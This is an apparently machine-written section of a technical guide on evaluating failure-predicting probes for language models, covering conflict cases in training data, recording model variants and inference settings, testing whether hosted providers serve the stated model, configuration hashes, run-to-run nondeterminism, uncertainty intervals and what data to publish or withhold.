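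Adding conflicting cases to the training data can help. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 1.000 on all three tests and 0.976 on the mixed responses after character prompts. The three tests were not an independent check, because the team had designed the training data to remove these rivals. Passing them also doesn't guarantee a high score on the mixed responses, since an earlier probe on Gemma 4 31B scored almost perfectly on all three but only 0.171 on the mixed responses. Including conflicts in training doesn't always solve the problem, as Lu's equal-weight direction shows, so the test set should include them whatever the training set contains.

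A probe may also have learned how difficult a question is in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether one model would answer correctly from the activations of a different model that read the same question. These probes usually did about as well as probes on the model's own activations, because the models both succeeded or both failed on about 75 to 80% of questions. Where the models disagreed, a model's own activations gave better predictions for factual questions but not for maths. Ashuach and colleagues used the disagreements only for testing. A probe trained on those cases alone could have predicted one model's success by detecting the other's failure.

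For the hypothetical suite, the evaluator could ask the model to judge each of its 1,800 attempted answers. If the model rejected 5% of its correct answers and endorsed 70% of its wrong ones, there would be 70 rejected correct answers and 280 endorsed wrong ones, or 350 conflict cases in total. A 20% test set would have only about 14 of the rejected correct answers, too few for a useful AUROC. The evaluator can instead divide the questions into five parts and score each part with a probe trained on the other four, so that all 350 conflict cases are used for testing.

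## Recording model variants, data versions and configurations

Every label in a suite describes how one model behaved when run in one way. A model variant consists of the weights and their revision, the numerical precision, the chat template (the fixed text that surrounds each question in the prompt) and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It also changes the activations, so a probe trained on one variant may not work on another.

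### Why a label belongs to one variant

Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) simulated quantization on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and had each copy answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions.

| Copy | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit original | 49.6% | 5.0% |
| 8-bit | 49.5% | None |
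| 6-bit | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 4-bit | 36.8% | 50.6% |

The first three accuracies are almost the same, although the labels behind them differ. A correct answer that changes becomes wrong, so accuracy can hold steady only if about as many wrong answers become correct. A 5% change would affect 100 answers in the hypothetical suite. An evaluator who reused the original model's labels for a quantized copy would add label errors that did not come from grading. Larger models may be less sensitive than this one.

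The inference engine, the software that runs the model, can matter even more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models at temperature 0 on the same GPU with five engines and a reference library, Hugging Face Transformers. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models on GSM8K.

| Software | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
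| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 90.83% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 90.47% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 90.45% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 90.45% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 90.45% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 90.75% |

Hidden defaults caused most of the large gaps. Ollama and LMDeploy added an extra start-of-text token to the DeepSeek model's prompts, although the team had already applied the full template. Removing it raised LMDeploy's score by 4.70 points, which closed almost the whole gap. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Mathematical reasoning requires repeating numbers and symbols, and switching the penalty off raised Ollama's score by 11.67 points, while removing the extra token raised it by 7.35. Those two gains add up to more than Ollama's 16.60-point gap, so their effects must overlap.

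More answers changed than the accuracy gap shows. Under Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different final answer from the reference on 27.37% of the problems, or about 360 of 1,319.

A wrapper around the engine can have a similar effect. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models through five frameworks. One framework, LangChain, used the same weights and engine as the reference and added only a layer of prompt handling. At temperature 0, this moved Llama-3.2-1B's scores by an average of 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, but Gemma-3-1B's by only 0.2. The engine vLLM had almost no effect on those two models but moved Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores by 2.5 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an effect measured on one model holds for another.

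Changing one option in an inference engine can change the text a model generates. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on the software that runs such models, reports that changing only the attention backend (the code that computes the attention step in each layer) changed the text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Different wording doesn't always change a label, but it does change the activations at every later token.

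Pape and colleagues also compared the activations layer by layer and found that small rounding differences built up from one layer to the next until a different token became the most probable. For the earlier toy probe with weights of −0.6 and 0.8, a rounding difference of 0.01 in each activation changes the score by at most 0.014, which would rarely matter. A different template can change the score much more, because the prompt may then end in a different token, and many probes read the activations at the last token.

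An evaluator can easily mix variants by accident, for example by generating the answers with a fast inference engine and then extracting the activations with Transformers. The labels then come from one variant and the activations from another. A simple check is to generate answers to a few hundred of the questions with Transformers too, and count how many labels differ.

### Identifying an open-weight model

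A model's name doesn't identify its variant. Masoudian and colleagues point out that Ollama downloads its own converted copy of the weights. Even "16-bit" is ambiguous, because it could mean either of two common formats, fp16 or bfloat16. Bfloat16 rounds more coarsely because it keeps 7 bits for the fraction, while fp16 keeps 10. Masoudian and colleagues describe their weights as fp16 in one passage and bfloat16 in another, so a reader can't tell which they used.

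The table lists what to record for a model that runs on the evaluator's own machines.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Repository, full revision identifier, checksum of each file | A repository's default version can change, and a local copy can differ from it |
| Precision | Number format, plus the method, bits and group size if quantized | In Khan and T's test, 44.0% of answers changed with 4 bits and groups of 32 weights, and 50.6% with groups of 128 |
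| Tokenizer | Revision, and any token that the software adds | The extra start token changed scores by several points |
| Template and system prompt | The full text of both | Some templates insert a default system prompt or today's date |
| Software | Engine and library versions, ideally as a container image | Defaults can change between versions |
| Hardware and engine options | GPU, batch size, attention backend, caching | Turning off one cache changed a score by 3.54 points |

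The last figure comes from Pape and colleagues' test on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, where 3.54 points is a net change of seven answers. They found no numerical option that consistently raised or lowered scores, so evaluators have no "safe" setting to choose and can only fix the options and record them.

### Models served over an interface

Hosted services don't normally return activations, so they matter mainly for failure predictors that read text or token probabilities. They also matter if the evaluator collects labels from a hosted copy of the model and trains a probe on a local copy.

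Providers of the same open-weight model can give noticeably different results. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints (services offered by particular providers) for gpt-oss-120B and found that scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and 9.5 points on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 9.5 points is about three problems and may be partly chance. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers also support different variants and context windows. A shorter window could cut off a long prompt or answer.

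Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every parameter sent, and any revision or system fingerprint that the service returns. If a router chooses the provider, the record should also include the provider chosen for each request and whether the router could retry or fall back to another model. The time of every call is worth storing because the service may change during a run. A dated model name narrows down the weights but doesn't identify the software that runs them.

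### Testing whether a provider serves the stated model

An evaluator with a trusted copy of a model can test whether a provider's copy behaves the same way. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sample completions of the same prompts from both copies and count the positions where two completions have the same token. If the models are the same, completions from different sources should match as often as completions from one source.

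Suppose the trusted copy writes "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the provider's copy writes "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two completions from each source match in two positions. The four pairs that mix sources match in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The test statistic is

2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3

The evaluator judges whether 3 is large by repeatedly shuffling the completions between the two groups and counting how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as high. Four completions are far too few to draw a conclusion. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the test detected a range of changes, such as quantization and watermarking, with a median probability of 77.4%.

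Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 had different output distributions from the weights Meta had published. The outputs of one provider's Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of them, Together AI, used quantization and still passed every test, so a pass doesn't prove that the weights are unmodified. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are too old to show how these providers behave now.

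Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several ways to detect a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model:

- Text classifiers could not tell quantized models from the originals. Their accuracy stayed near 50%.
- Asking a model what it was revealed at best its family, and a system prompt could make it give a false name.
- Benchmark scores were usually too close. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B scored 77.84% on the exam benchmark MMLU, compared with 78.17% for the original.
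- Exact comparison failed even for honest providers. At temperature 0, no provider's output exactly matched the local output on any of 100 prompts.
- The test from *Model Equality Testing* had little power against quantization of smaller models. For a larger one, it did no better than chance when only 20% of the responses came from the quantized copy.

Token probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they also shifted with software and hardware, and many providers don't return them. Cai and colleagues think the most robust solution is secure hardware that can attest to the code and weights it runs, but providers would have to adopt it.

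A rejection is therefore more informative than a pass. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of commercial models. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini on two benchmarks, but the paper warns that a pass does not prove a reseller is serving the model it advertises. An evaluator can still use the test to monitor a long run. Gao and colleagues note that the trusted sample can come from the same service at an earlier date, so the evaluator could send the same 25 prompts on the first and last days. If the test then rejects, the labels probably come from more than one variant.

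### The same benchmark name with different labels

Records also need to specify the data version, because a benchmark's name alone doesn't determine its labels. For example, an answer of 8,333 to the question about United Nations volunteers is a failure under SimpleQA's original key but a success under SimpleQA Verified. Two research teams that both report using "SimpleQA" could therefore train probes on opposite labels for the same response.

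The software that loads and scores the questions can also change the labels. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because two evaluators used different evaluation software. If both ran all 14,042 questions, at least about 2,000 of them received different labels.

A loader can even reverse what a label means. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found this error in their own code for testing safety benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. Their loader treated the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer, so a Mistral model that almost always chose the stereotype scored 0.99 and looked extremely fair. They also found that one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, listed the correct options first, which gives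 a high score to any model that prefers early options. A Qwen model scored 1.000 on that version in an initial run, but 0.485 after they switched to another version and shuffled the options.

### What to record about the data

The evaluator should save the exact revision of each source dataset and a checksum of the final file. The record should also list every item removed by a filter and the reason for removing it, because others can't rebuild the set from a note such as "We removed ambiguous questions."

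Each question needs a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on its position. If the identifiers are row numbers and the evaluator deletes question 17 of 2,000, the 1,983 questions after it get new numbers. Labels stored under the old numbers would then be matched to the wrong questions.

For the same reason, the file should record whether each question is in the training, validation or test set. A random seed isn't enough, because the same seed can produce a different split after someone deletes or reorders questions. Subhnil and colleagues had no record of the training traces or the split for one of their probes, so when they compared it with another probe, they warned that its training data might have included some of the test cases.

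Corrected keys need a log. *Auditing the Audit* gives a template for recording software faults, and most of it works for answer keys too. For the GSM8K problem about apples, an entry would contain:

- the question's identifier and the date
- how the reviewer found the error
- the old key (150), the new key (240) and the reason for the change
- every model whose labels changed, with the old and new labels
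- the effect on the failure rate and the probe's AUROC
- whether the mistake came with the dataset or from an earlier repair
- whether anything remains unfixed

The question about earlier repairs is there because a fix can introduce a new fault. While repairing another problem, Li and colleagues changed their scorer for the toxicity benchmark ToxiGen to compare the probabilities of two answer words. The scorer checked only the 50 most probable tokens, and on most items neither word was among them. On those items it defaulted to the more common class, so changes to the prompt's format seemed to have no effect. They found the fault only by inspecting the stored probabilities, so the grader's raw output for each item is worth keeping along with the final label.

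### Computing a configuration hash

A full record can contain hundreds of settings, too many to compare by eye. A configuration hash is a short string computed from all of them. The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits, called a digest. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one.

1. Resolve all the defaults. The evaluator writes down the value that the software will actually use for every setting, including those that nobody set.
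2. Write the settings in a fixed order and format. Alphabetical order works, with one rule for spaces and one for numbers. Otherwise "1" and "1.0", or the same two settings in a different order, would give different digests for identical runs.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the resulting text.
4. Store the full file beside the digest, since nobody can work backwards from a digest to the settings.

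Suppose two runs use an engine with a default repetition penalty of 1.1. In run A the evaluator sets the penalty to 1.0, and in run B nobody mentions it. After the first two steps, their generation settings are:

```
A: {"max_new_tokens":2048,"repetition_penalty":1.0,"temperature":0.0,"top_p":1.0}
B: {"max_new_tokens":2048,"repetition_penalty":1.1,"temperature":0.0,"top_p":1.0}
```

The evaluator hashes the braces and the text inside them, but not the letters A and B. The digests differ, so the runs had different settings. Comparing the two stored files shows that the difference is the penalty.

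The first step matters most here because without it, run B's file would not mention a penalty. If someone reused that file with an engine whose default is 1.0, the digest would stay the same even though the model's behaviour had changed. Defaults are a common source of differences. In Masoudian and colleagues' study, one wrapper around the reference library gave scores identical to the library's at temperature 0 with matched settings, but differed significantly in 19 of 33 comparisons when each framework used its own defaults.

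### Separate hashes for separate parts

Five separate hashes are more useful than one hash for the whole experiment, because a single hash would change whenever anything changed and wouldn't show which part was different.

| Hash | What it covers | Example of a change it would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Questions, keys, identifiers and splits | A corrected key |
| Rendered prompts | The exact token numbers that the model receives | A hidden start token |
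| Generation | The model variant and sampling settings | A different repetition penalty |
| Grader | Parser code, or the judge's version, prompt and settings | A new rule in the judge's prompt |
| Probe | Layer, token position, training settings and final weights | A probe that reads a different layer |

If two runs have different labels and the grader hash is the only hash that differs, the evaluator can re-mark the stored responses without running the model again. If only the data hash changed because an answer key was corrected, the activations are still valid, and the evaluator only needs to update the labels and retrain the probe.

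The prompt hash should cover token IDs, not text. Pape and colleagues applied the template themselves and told Ollama to use the prompt unchanged, but Ollama still added the start token. A hash of the text they sent would have matched across engines even though the models received different input. If an engine doesn't report the tokens it used, comparing its prompt token count with the expected count can reveal an added token.

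### What a hash cannot show

A matching configuration hash shows that two runs had the same recorded settings, but not that the software applied them. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li and colleagues wrote code to change how the answer options were labelled, so they could test whether scores depended on irrelevant formatting. The code stored the new style as a setting on each question. The older prompt builder read that setting, but the newer scorer used its own prompt builder, which didn't. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, every supposedly changed prompt was identical to the original.

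A reader of the results would have concluded that the models were robust to this change. Checking the older prompt builder would have revealed almost nothing wrong, since only 0.2% and 1.8% of its prompts were unchanged on the two benchmarks. The paper lists the versions of Python, PyTorch and Transformers, and the code pinned the model revisions, but these records don't show whether a setting reached the prompt.

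Separate hashes for the configuration and the prompt would have exposed the fault, because the configuration hashes would have differed between the two conditions while the prompt hashes stayed the same. This works only if the evaluator computes the prompt hash from the input the scorer actually uses. For settings that don't affect the prompt, the evaluator can run a small test with an extreme value. For example, limiting the output to five tokens should visibly cut off the answers.

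A hash also covers only what someone recorded. If the file omits the attention backend, two runs with different backends will have the same hash. Even two runs with identical settings can give different answers because of variation within the engine.

A digest can't replace a lost record. Subhnil and colleagues recovered the 4,096-token limit of their restarts, called rollouts, from the stored data and the temperature of 0.7 from their notes. They could not recover the random seed, the strings that end generation, or the setting that restricts sampling to the more probable tokens, and they had not kept the script that generated the rollouts. Other researchers can reanalyse the stored rollouts but can't generate new ones in exactly the same way.

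Recording only the temperature would also be misleading, because each set of 8 or 16 rollouts included one at temperature 0, which counted for an eighth or a sixteenth of the success rate. The record therefore needs to describe the sampling procedure as well as list the values.

Activations need an equally exact record. For about half of the traces in the same study, the token position stored for the final step belonged to an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues report this error but did not recompute the results with corrected positions. Storing the token itself with each activation would make such an error easier to notice.

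### Existing tools and guidance

Many published experiments lack basic records. Pape and colleagues used a language model to examine 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers without code, only 36% named the software that ran the model. Of the 6,098 that linked to a GitHub repository, 63% provided a file listing the software needed, and such files don't always specify exact versions.

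Evaluation software can produce much of the record automatically. The LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and Inspect are widely used, but Batzner and colleagues note that the three packages' log formats are incompatible. *Every Eval Ever* offers a shared format and converters for all three. Each record describes the source, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores. A companion file can hold the prompt, output, reference answer and score for every question. A failure predictor needs this file because an average score doesn't label individual questions. The format also marks missing settings as unknown instead of filling in a default.

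Batzner and colleagues identify each run by a random identifier rather than a hash of its settings, because they don't assume that a fixed list of settings fully describes an evaluation. This keeps repeated or conflicting results visible as separate records. Random identifiers work well alongside configuration hashes, which can be used to find runs with the same recorded settings.

Croissant is a standard metadata format for datasets, and its development process inspired that of *Every Eval Ever*. Croissant describes the data but not the evaluation, so an evaluator would need both formats.

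Official guidance is recent and fairly general. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST said that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" and invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators who refine their prompts or grading rules to document each revision, the reason for it, and how the results changed. The document covers the use of existing automated evaluations but not how to build new ones.

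The *Every Eval Ever* format has no main block specifically for probes, but an evaluator could use its field for additional details to record the layer, the token position, the number format of the activations and the five hashes. The activations are usually too large for such a record, so it is more practical to store them in a separate file with its own checksum. In the hypothetical suite, one layer produces 2,560 16-bit numbers per question, which takes about 10 megabytes for all 2,000 questions. All 36 layers take about 370 megabytes.

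## Repeating the run and publishing the results

Two runs with identical configuration hashes can give different answers, even at temperature 0, because of rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

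The order in which the engine adds numbers depends on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. But the engine splits its sums differently at different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

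The lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then made the GPU code batch-invariant, so the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 completions matched.

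Larger batches don't always change a model's output more. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, one prompt produced the same text in batches of 32 and 128 as it did when run alone, but in a batch of 8 the text differed from token 58 onwards.

A rounding difference changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and switching to another type of GPU shifted it by a median of 0.063. At that rate, a 1,000-token solution will contain about ten near ties, while a ten-token answer will usually contain none. This fits the results in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), where at most 1.5% of labels changed between runs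 on short classification tasks, compared with up to 9.8% on GSM8K.

### Changes in accuracy and in labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on five benchmarks at temperature 0 for *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They used 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two of the models.

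| Model and test | bfloat16 | fp16 | 32-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a variation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about a point, although more than 90% of its bfloat16 responses diverged at some point. With 32-bit arithmetic, 2.2% of responses diverged. Yuan and colleagues recommend either a single run at temperature 0 with 32-bit precision, which takes about twice the memory and time, or several sampled runs with error bars.

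For a failure predictor, changes in individual labels matter more than changes in overall accuracy. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated temperature-0 runs of four models on three question sets. Between 0.2% and 4.9% of outcomes switched between correct and wrong, depending on the model and question set. Rewording questions without changing their meaning switched up to 16.4% of outcomes, so a label for one wording may not hold for another.

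Some apparent hardware noise comes from changes in the prompt. The Llama 3.2 template inserts the current date, and when Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the date change alone produced differences on up to 37.6% of prompts. Comparing hashes of the rendered prompts between runs would reveal the change.

The inference engines vLLM and SGLang can both run in a batch-invariant mode. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes SGLang's version. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports a test of vLLM's version in which eight senders submitted requests at once. With the mode off, Gemma 4 31B's output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and its label varied on 5. Turning the mode on removed all of this variation and made the run take 18% longer. Even with the mode on, outputs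 changed on a different model of GPU.

A deterministic engine makes a label repeatable but no more representative. The most common completion of the Feynman prompt appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so fixing the arithmetic selects one of 80 possible texts. For a question near a tie, the success rate over several attempts is still the better label.

### Variation in the judge

Judge models vary in the same way. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare the same pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9%. The highest rate for any judge on any benchmark was 9.7%. Choosing the better of two good answers is probably harder than marking one against a key, so these rates may overestimate the disagreement in a factual suite.

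Suzuki's task was closer to marking, since the models labelled documents as meeting a requirement or not. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments five times on each of two days, and 12 of them changed at least one label. Both deployments of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave stable labels within each day but changed one or two labels between days, so a repeat test should cover more than one day.

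Published flip rates are not all comparable. Ayyagari measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree, while Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures the share of runs outside the majority. If ten runs split 7 to 3, the first measure gives 21 of 45 pairs, or 47%, and the second gives 30%. The example below uses the first measure.

### A worked example on 200 questions

The evaluator draws 200 of the hypothetical suite's 2,000 questions at random and merges the classes into "correct" and "not correct". The test then has two parts:

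1. Run the whole pipeline five times, with a new response and a new verdict each time. Shuffle the questions between runs, because sending the same requests in the same order to an idle machine may recreate the same batches and hide the variation.
2. Grade the first run's responses four more times without changing them.

Each question now has five labels from full reruns and five from regrading alone. Within each set of five, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree if four labels agree and one differs, and 6 disagree if the labels split 3 to 2.

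| How the five labels split | Questions, full reruns | Questions, regrading only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 178 | 193 |
| 4 to 1 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 to 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Flip rate | 5.2% | 1.6% |

The first flip rate is (14 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.6) / 200, or 5.2%. Subtracting the second, 1.6%, leaves 3.6% for generation. Subtraction works because a two-class label's flip rate is, on average, twice its variance, and the variances from generation and grading add up. A majority vote over repeated gradings could therefore remove at most 1.6 of the 5.2 percentage points. The second part is unnecessary when the grader is a parser, but necessary when it is a test program. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that, under a time limit, a program can pass on one submission and identical code can fail on the next.

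With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the full flip rate is about 3% to 7%. At a rate of 5.2%, two complete runs of the suite would disagree on about 104 labels. If the flips are balanced, about 52 of the 600 recorded failures, or 9%, would become successes.

A low flip rate can still be serious when failures are rare. If two runs disagreed on only 2% of the stronger model's 1,800 answers, 36 labels would differ, and about 18 of its 45 failures would not recur. The judge that Glass and Miron ran five times shows the same pattern. Any two passes agreed on about 98% of examples, even though its refusal flags were unstable. The evaluator should therefore report both the overall flip rate and the share of failures that recur.

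Either generation or grading can be the larger source of variation in scores. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three responses per question from each of three models and graded each response three times. The scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between responses as between gradings. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), by contrast, consistent differences between judges outweighed the variation between responses. Repeated grading by one judge can't reveal those differences, so it doesn't replace checking the judge against people.

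### Intervals, splits and seeds

Repeated runs of the same questions can't show how the results would change with other questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Extra runs reduce only the second term. Zhou and colleagues gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each. On average, a model passed or failed 79.7% of the problems on all five runs. Treating the 495 runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. The correct width is larger by a factor of

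√(1 + (R − 1)ρ)

where R is the number of runs and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between questions. With R = 5 and their median ρ of 0.744, the factor is 1.99. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, so once the flip rate is known, more questions are usually the better purchase. They ran the models at temperature 0.3, and repetition would help more at higher temperatures.

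To compute an interval for the probe's AUROC, the evaluator resamples questions and keeps all the responses to each question together. With 360 held-out questions, the evaluator draws 360 with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the split kept related questions together, the evaluator should also resample them as a group.

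A question drawn three times in a resample must count three times. A typical resample has only about 228 different questions, and the other 132 draws are repeats. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that their code for *A Heckler in the Hidden State* merged the repeats, so they did not interpret the resulting intervals.

This interval treats the probe as fixed. To see how much the result depends on the training data, the evaluator should repeat the split, say 20 times, and report the standard deviation. Dividing the standard deviation by √20 would overstate the precision, because all the splits reuse the same questions. Random seeds matter for small neural networks, so it is sensible to use five or more. They make little difference to regularised logistic regression, which has a single best solution, and none to the mean difference. A full report might read: "AUROC 0.85, 95% interval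 0.79 to 0.91 over questions, standard deviation 0.03 over 20 splits."

Two probes should be compared on the same resampled questions, using the paired difference in each resample. Wang shows that when comparing two models on HumanEval's 164 tasks, an unpaired test needs a gap of about 11 points for significance, while a paired test needs about 8. Also averaging repeated answers lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

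### What to publish

Others should be able to check each stage without repeating the earlier ones. For the hypothetical suite, that requires:

- the questions, keys, correction log and splits
- every raw response, including those that are unusable or cut off
- every label, with the grader's version, prompt and raw verdict
- each annotator's labels before anyone settled the disagreements, under a code instead of a name
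- the activations, or the token numbers, model revision and script needed to regenerate them
- the probe's weights, constant, layer, token position and any scaling
- the code that turns these files into each table and figure

Researchers often leave out activations first because of their size, but the hypothetical suite's activations are small enough to share. When activations are too large, a few stored examples let others check that the ones they regenerate are close. A hash of each stage's output also helps locate differences between runs. When Suzuki switched off batch invariance in one stage of a document pipeline at a time, the hashes showed which stage had changed.

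### Levels of release

Miglani and colleagues trained probes to tell passing programs from failing ones in six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Their package contains the measurements behind the figures, so anyone can redraw the figures without running a model. It doesn't contain the activations or some of the code that captured them, and they didn't record model and dataset revisions consistently.

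Without the activations, other researchers can't refit the probes. Refitting would be useful because the team chose the best layer using the same scores that it reported, and an outsider with the activations could repeat the choice on separate data. In five of the six models, the curves rebuilt from the summaries also peak at a different layer from the one originally chosen, and nobody can resolve this discrepancy from the package alone.

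| What is public | Example | What others can do | What they can't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data behind the figures | Miglani and colleagues | Redraw the figures | Refit a probe |
| Outcome of every run | Zhou and colleagues | Recompute intervals and comparisons | Check a verdict |
| Responses, labels and judge prompt | Glass and Miron | Regrade and study disagreements | Test a probe without running a model |
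| Activations, splits and probe weights as well | The hypothetical suite | Refit and rescore the probe | Confirm which model produced the activations |
| Full configuration and generation code as well | The hypothetical suite | Repeat everything | Expect identical text on other hardware |

The fourth level is a sensible minimum for a probe study because it lets others test a different layer, split or baseline on an ordinary computer.

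### What to withhold and what can replace it

Some suites contain harmful requests, and a model's answers to them may be more dangerous than the requests. The evaluator can publish the labels, the category of each request and harmless examples in the same format, and share the full requests and answers only with vetted researchers. Activations may reveal part of the text they came from, so they should have the same restrictions.

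Publishing labels carries some risk too. Glass and Miron acknowledge that theirs could help someone remove refusals from training data and produce a less guarded model. They judge the added risk small, since the text was already public and other resources serve that purpose better.

Private test questions lose their value if future models train on them. The raw responses must also stay private because they often repeat the questions. The evaluator can release similar questions from the same generator and offer to score other people's predictors on the private set. The evaluator can also publish a hash of the private file, so that readers can check that nobody changed the file before its release. Someone could easily guess a short question and confirm the guess against its hash, so each hashed file needs to include a long random string that stays secret until the release.

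When a licence doesn't allow the text to be republished, researchers usually release a list of source identifiers and positions, a checksum, and a script that rebuilds the questions from a licensed copy. Zhou and colleagues released problem numbers, outcomes and analysis code, but not the programs the models wrote, so others can look up each problem but can't regrade the answers. Glass and Miron could publish their whole corpus because its licence allowed it.

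### A table for judging a finished suite

| Item | Acceptable evidence | Sign that it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome definition | A dated label scheme with borderline cases | No rule for "I don't know" |
| Answer keys | Review of all recorded failures and a random sample of successes | No estimate of the share of wrong keys |
| Grader | Both error rates, from human labels on this model's answers | Only an overall agreement figure |
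| Label errors | Estimates of α and β, and scores under a second kind of grader | One grader and one AUROC |
| Split | No question or near-duplicate on both sides | A random split of responses |
| Layer choice | A validation set separate from the test set | The best test score of any layer |
| What the probe detects | Baselines for length and text, and cases where rival explanations conflict | A comparison only with chance |
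| Model variant | Weights revision, precision, template, engine and hashes | Only the model's name |
| Repeatability | Flip rates for generation and grading, from at least five runs | "Temperature 0" as the only evidence |
| Uncertainty | Number of failures, intervals over questions, and spread over splits | Error bars over runs or seeds alone |
| Release | Files that let others check each stage separately | Only figures or average scores |
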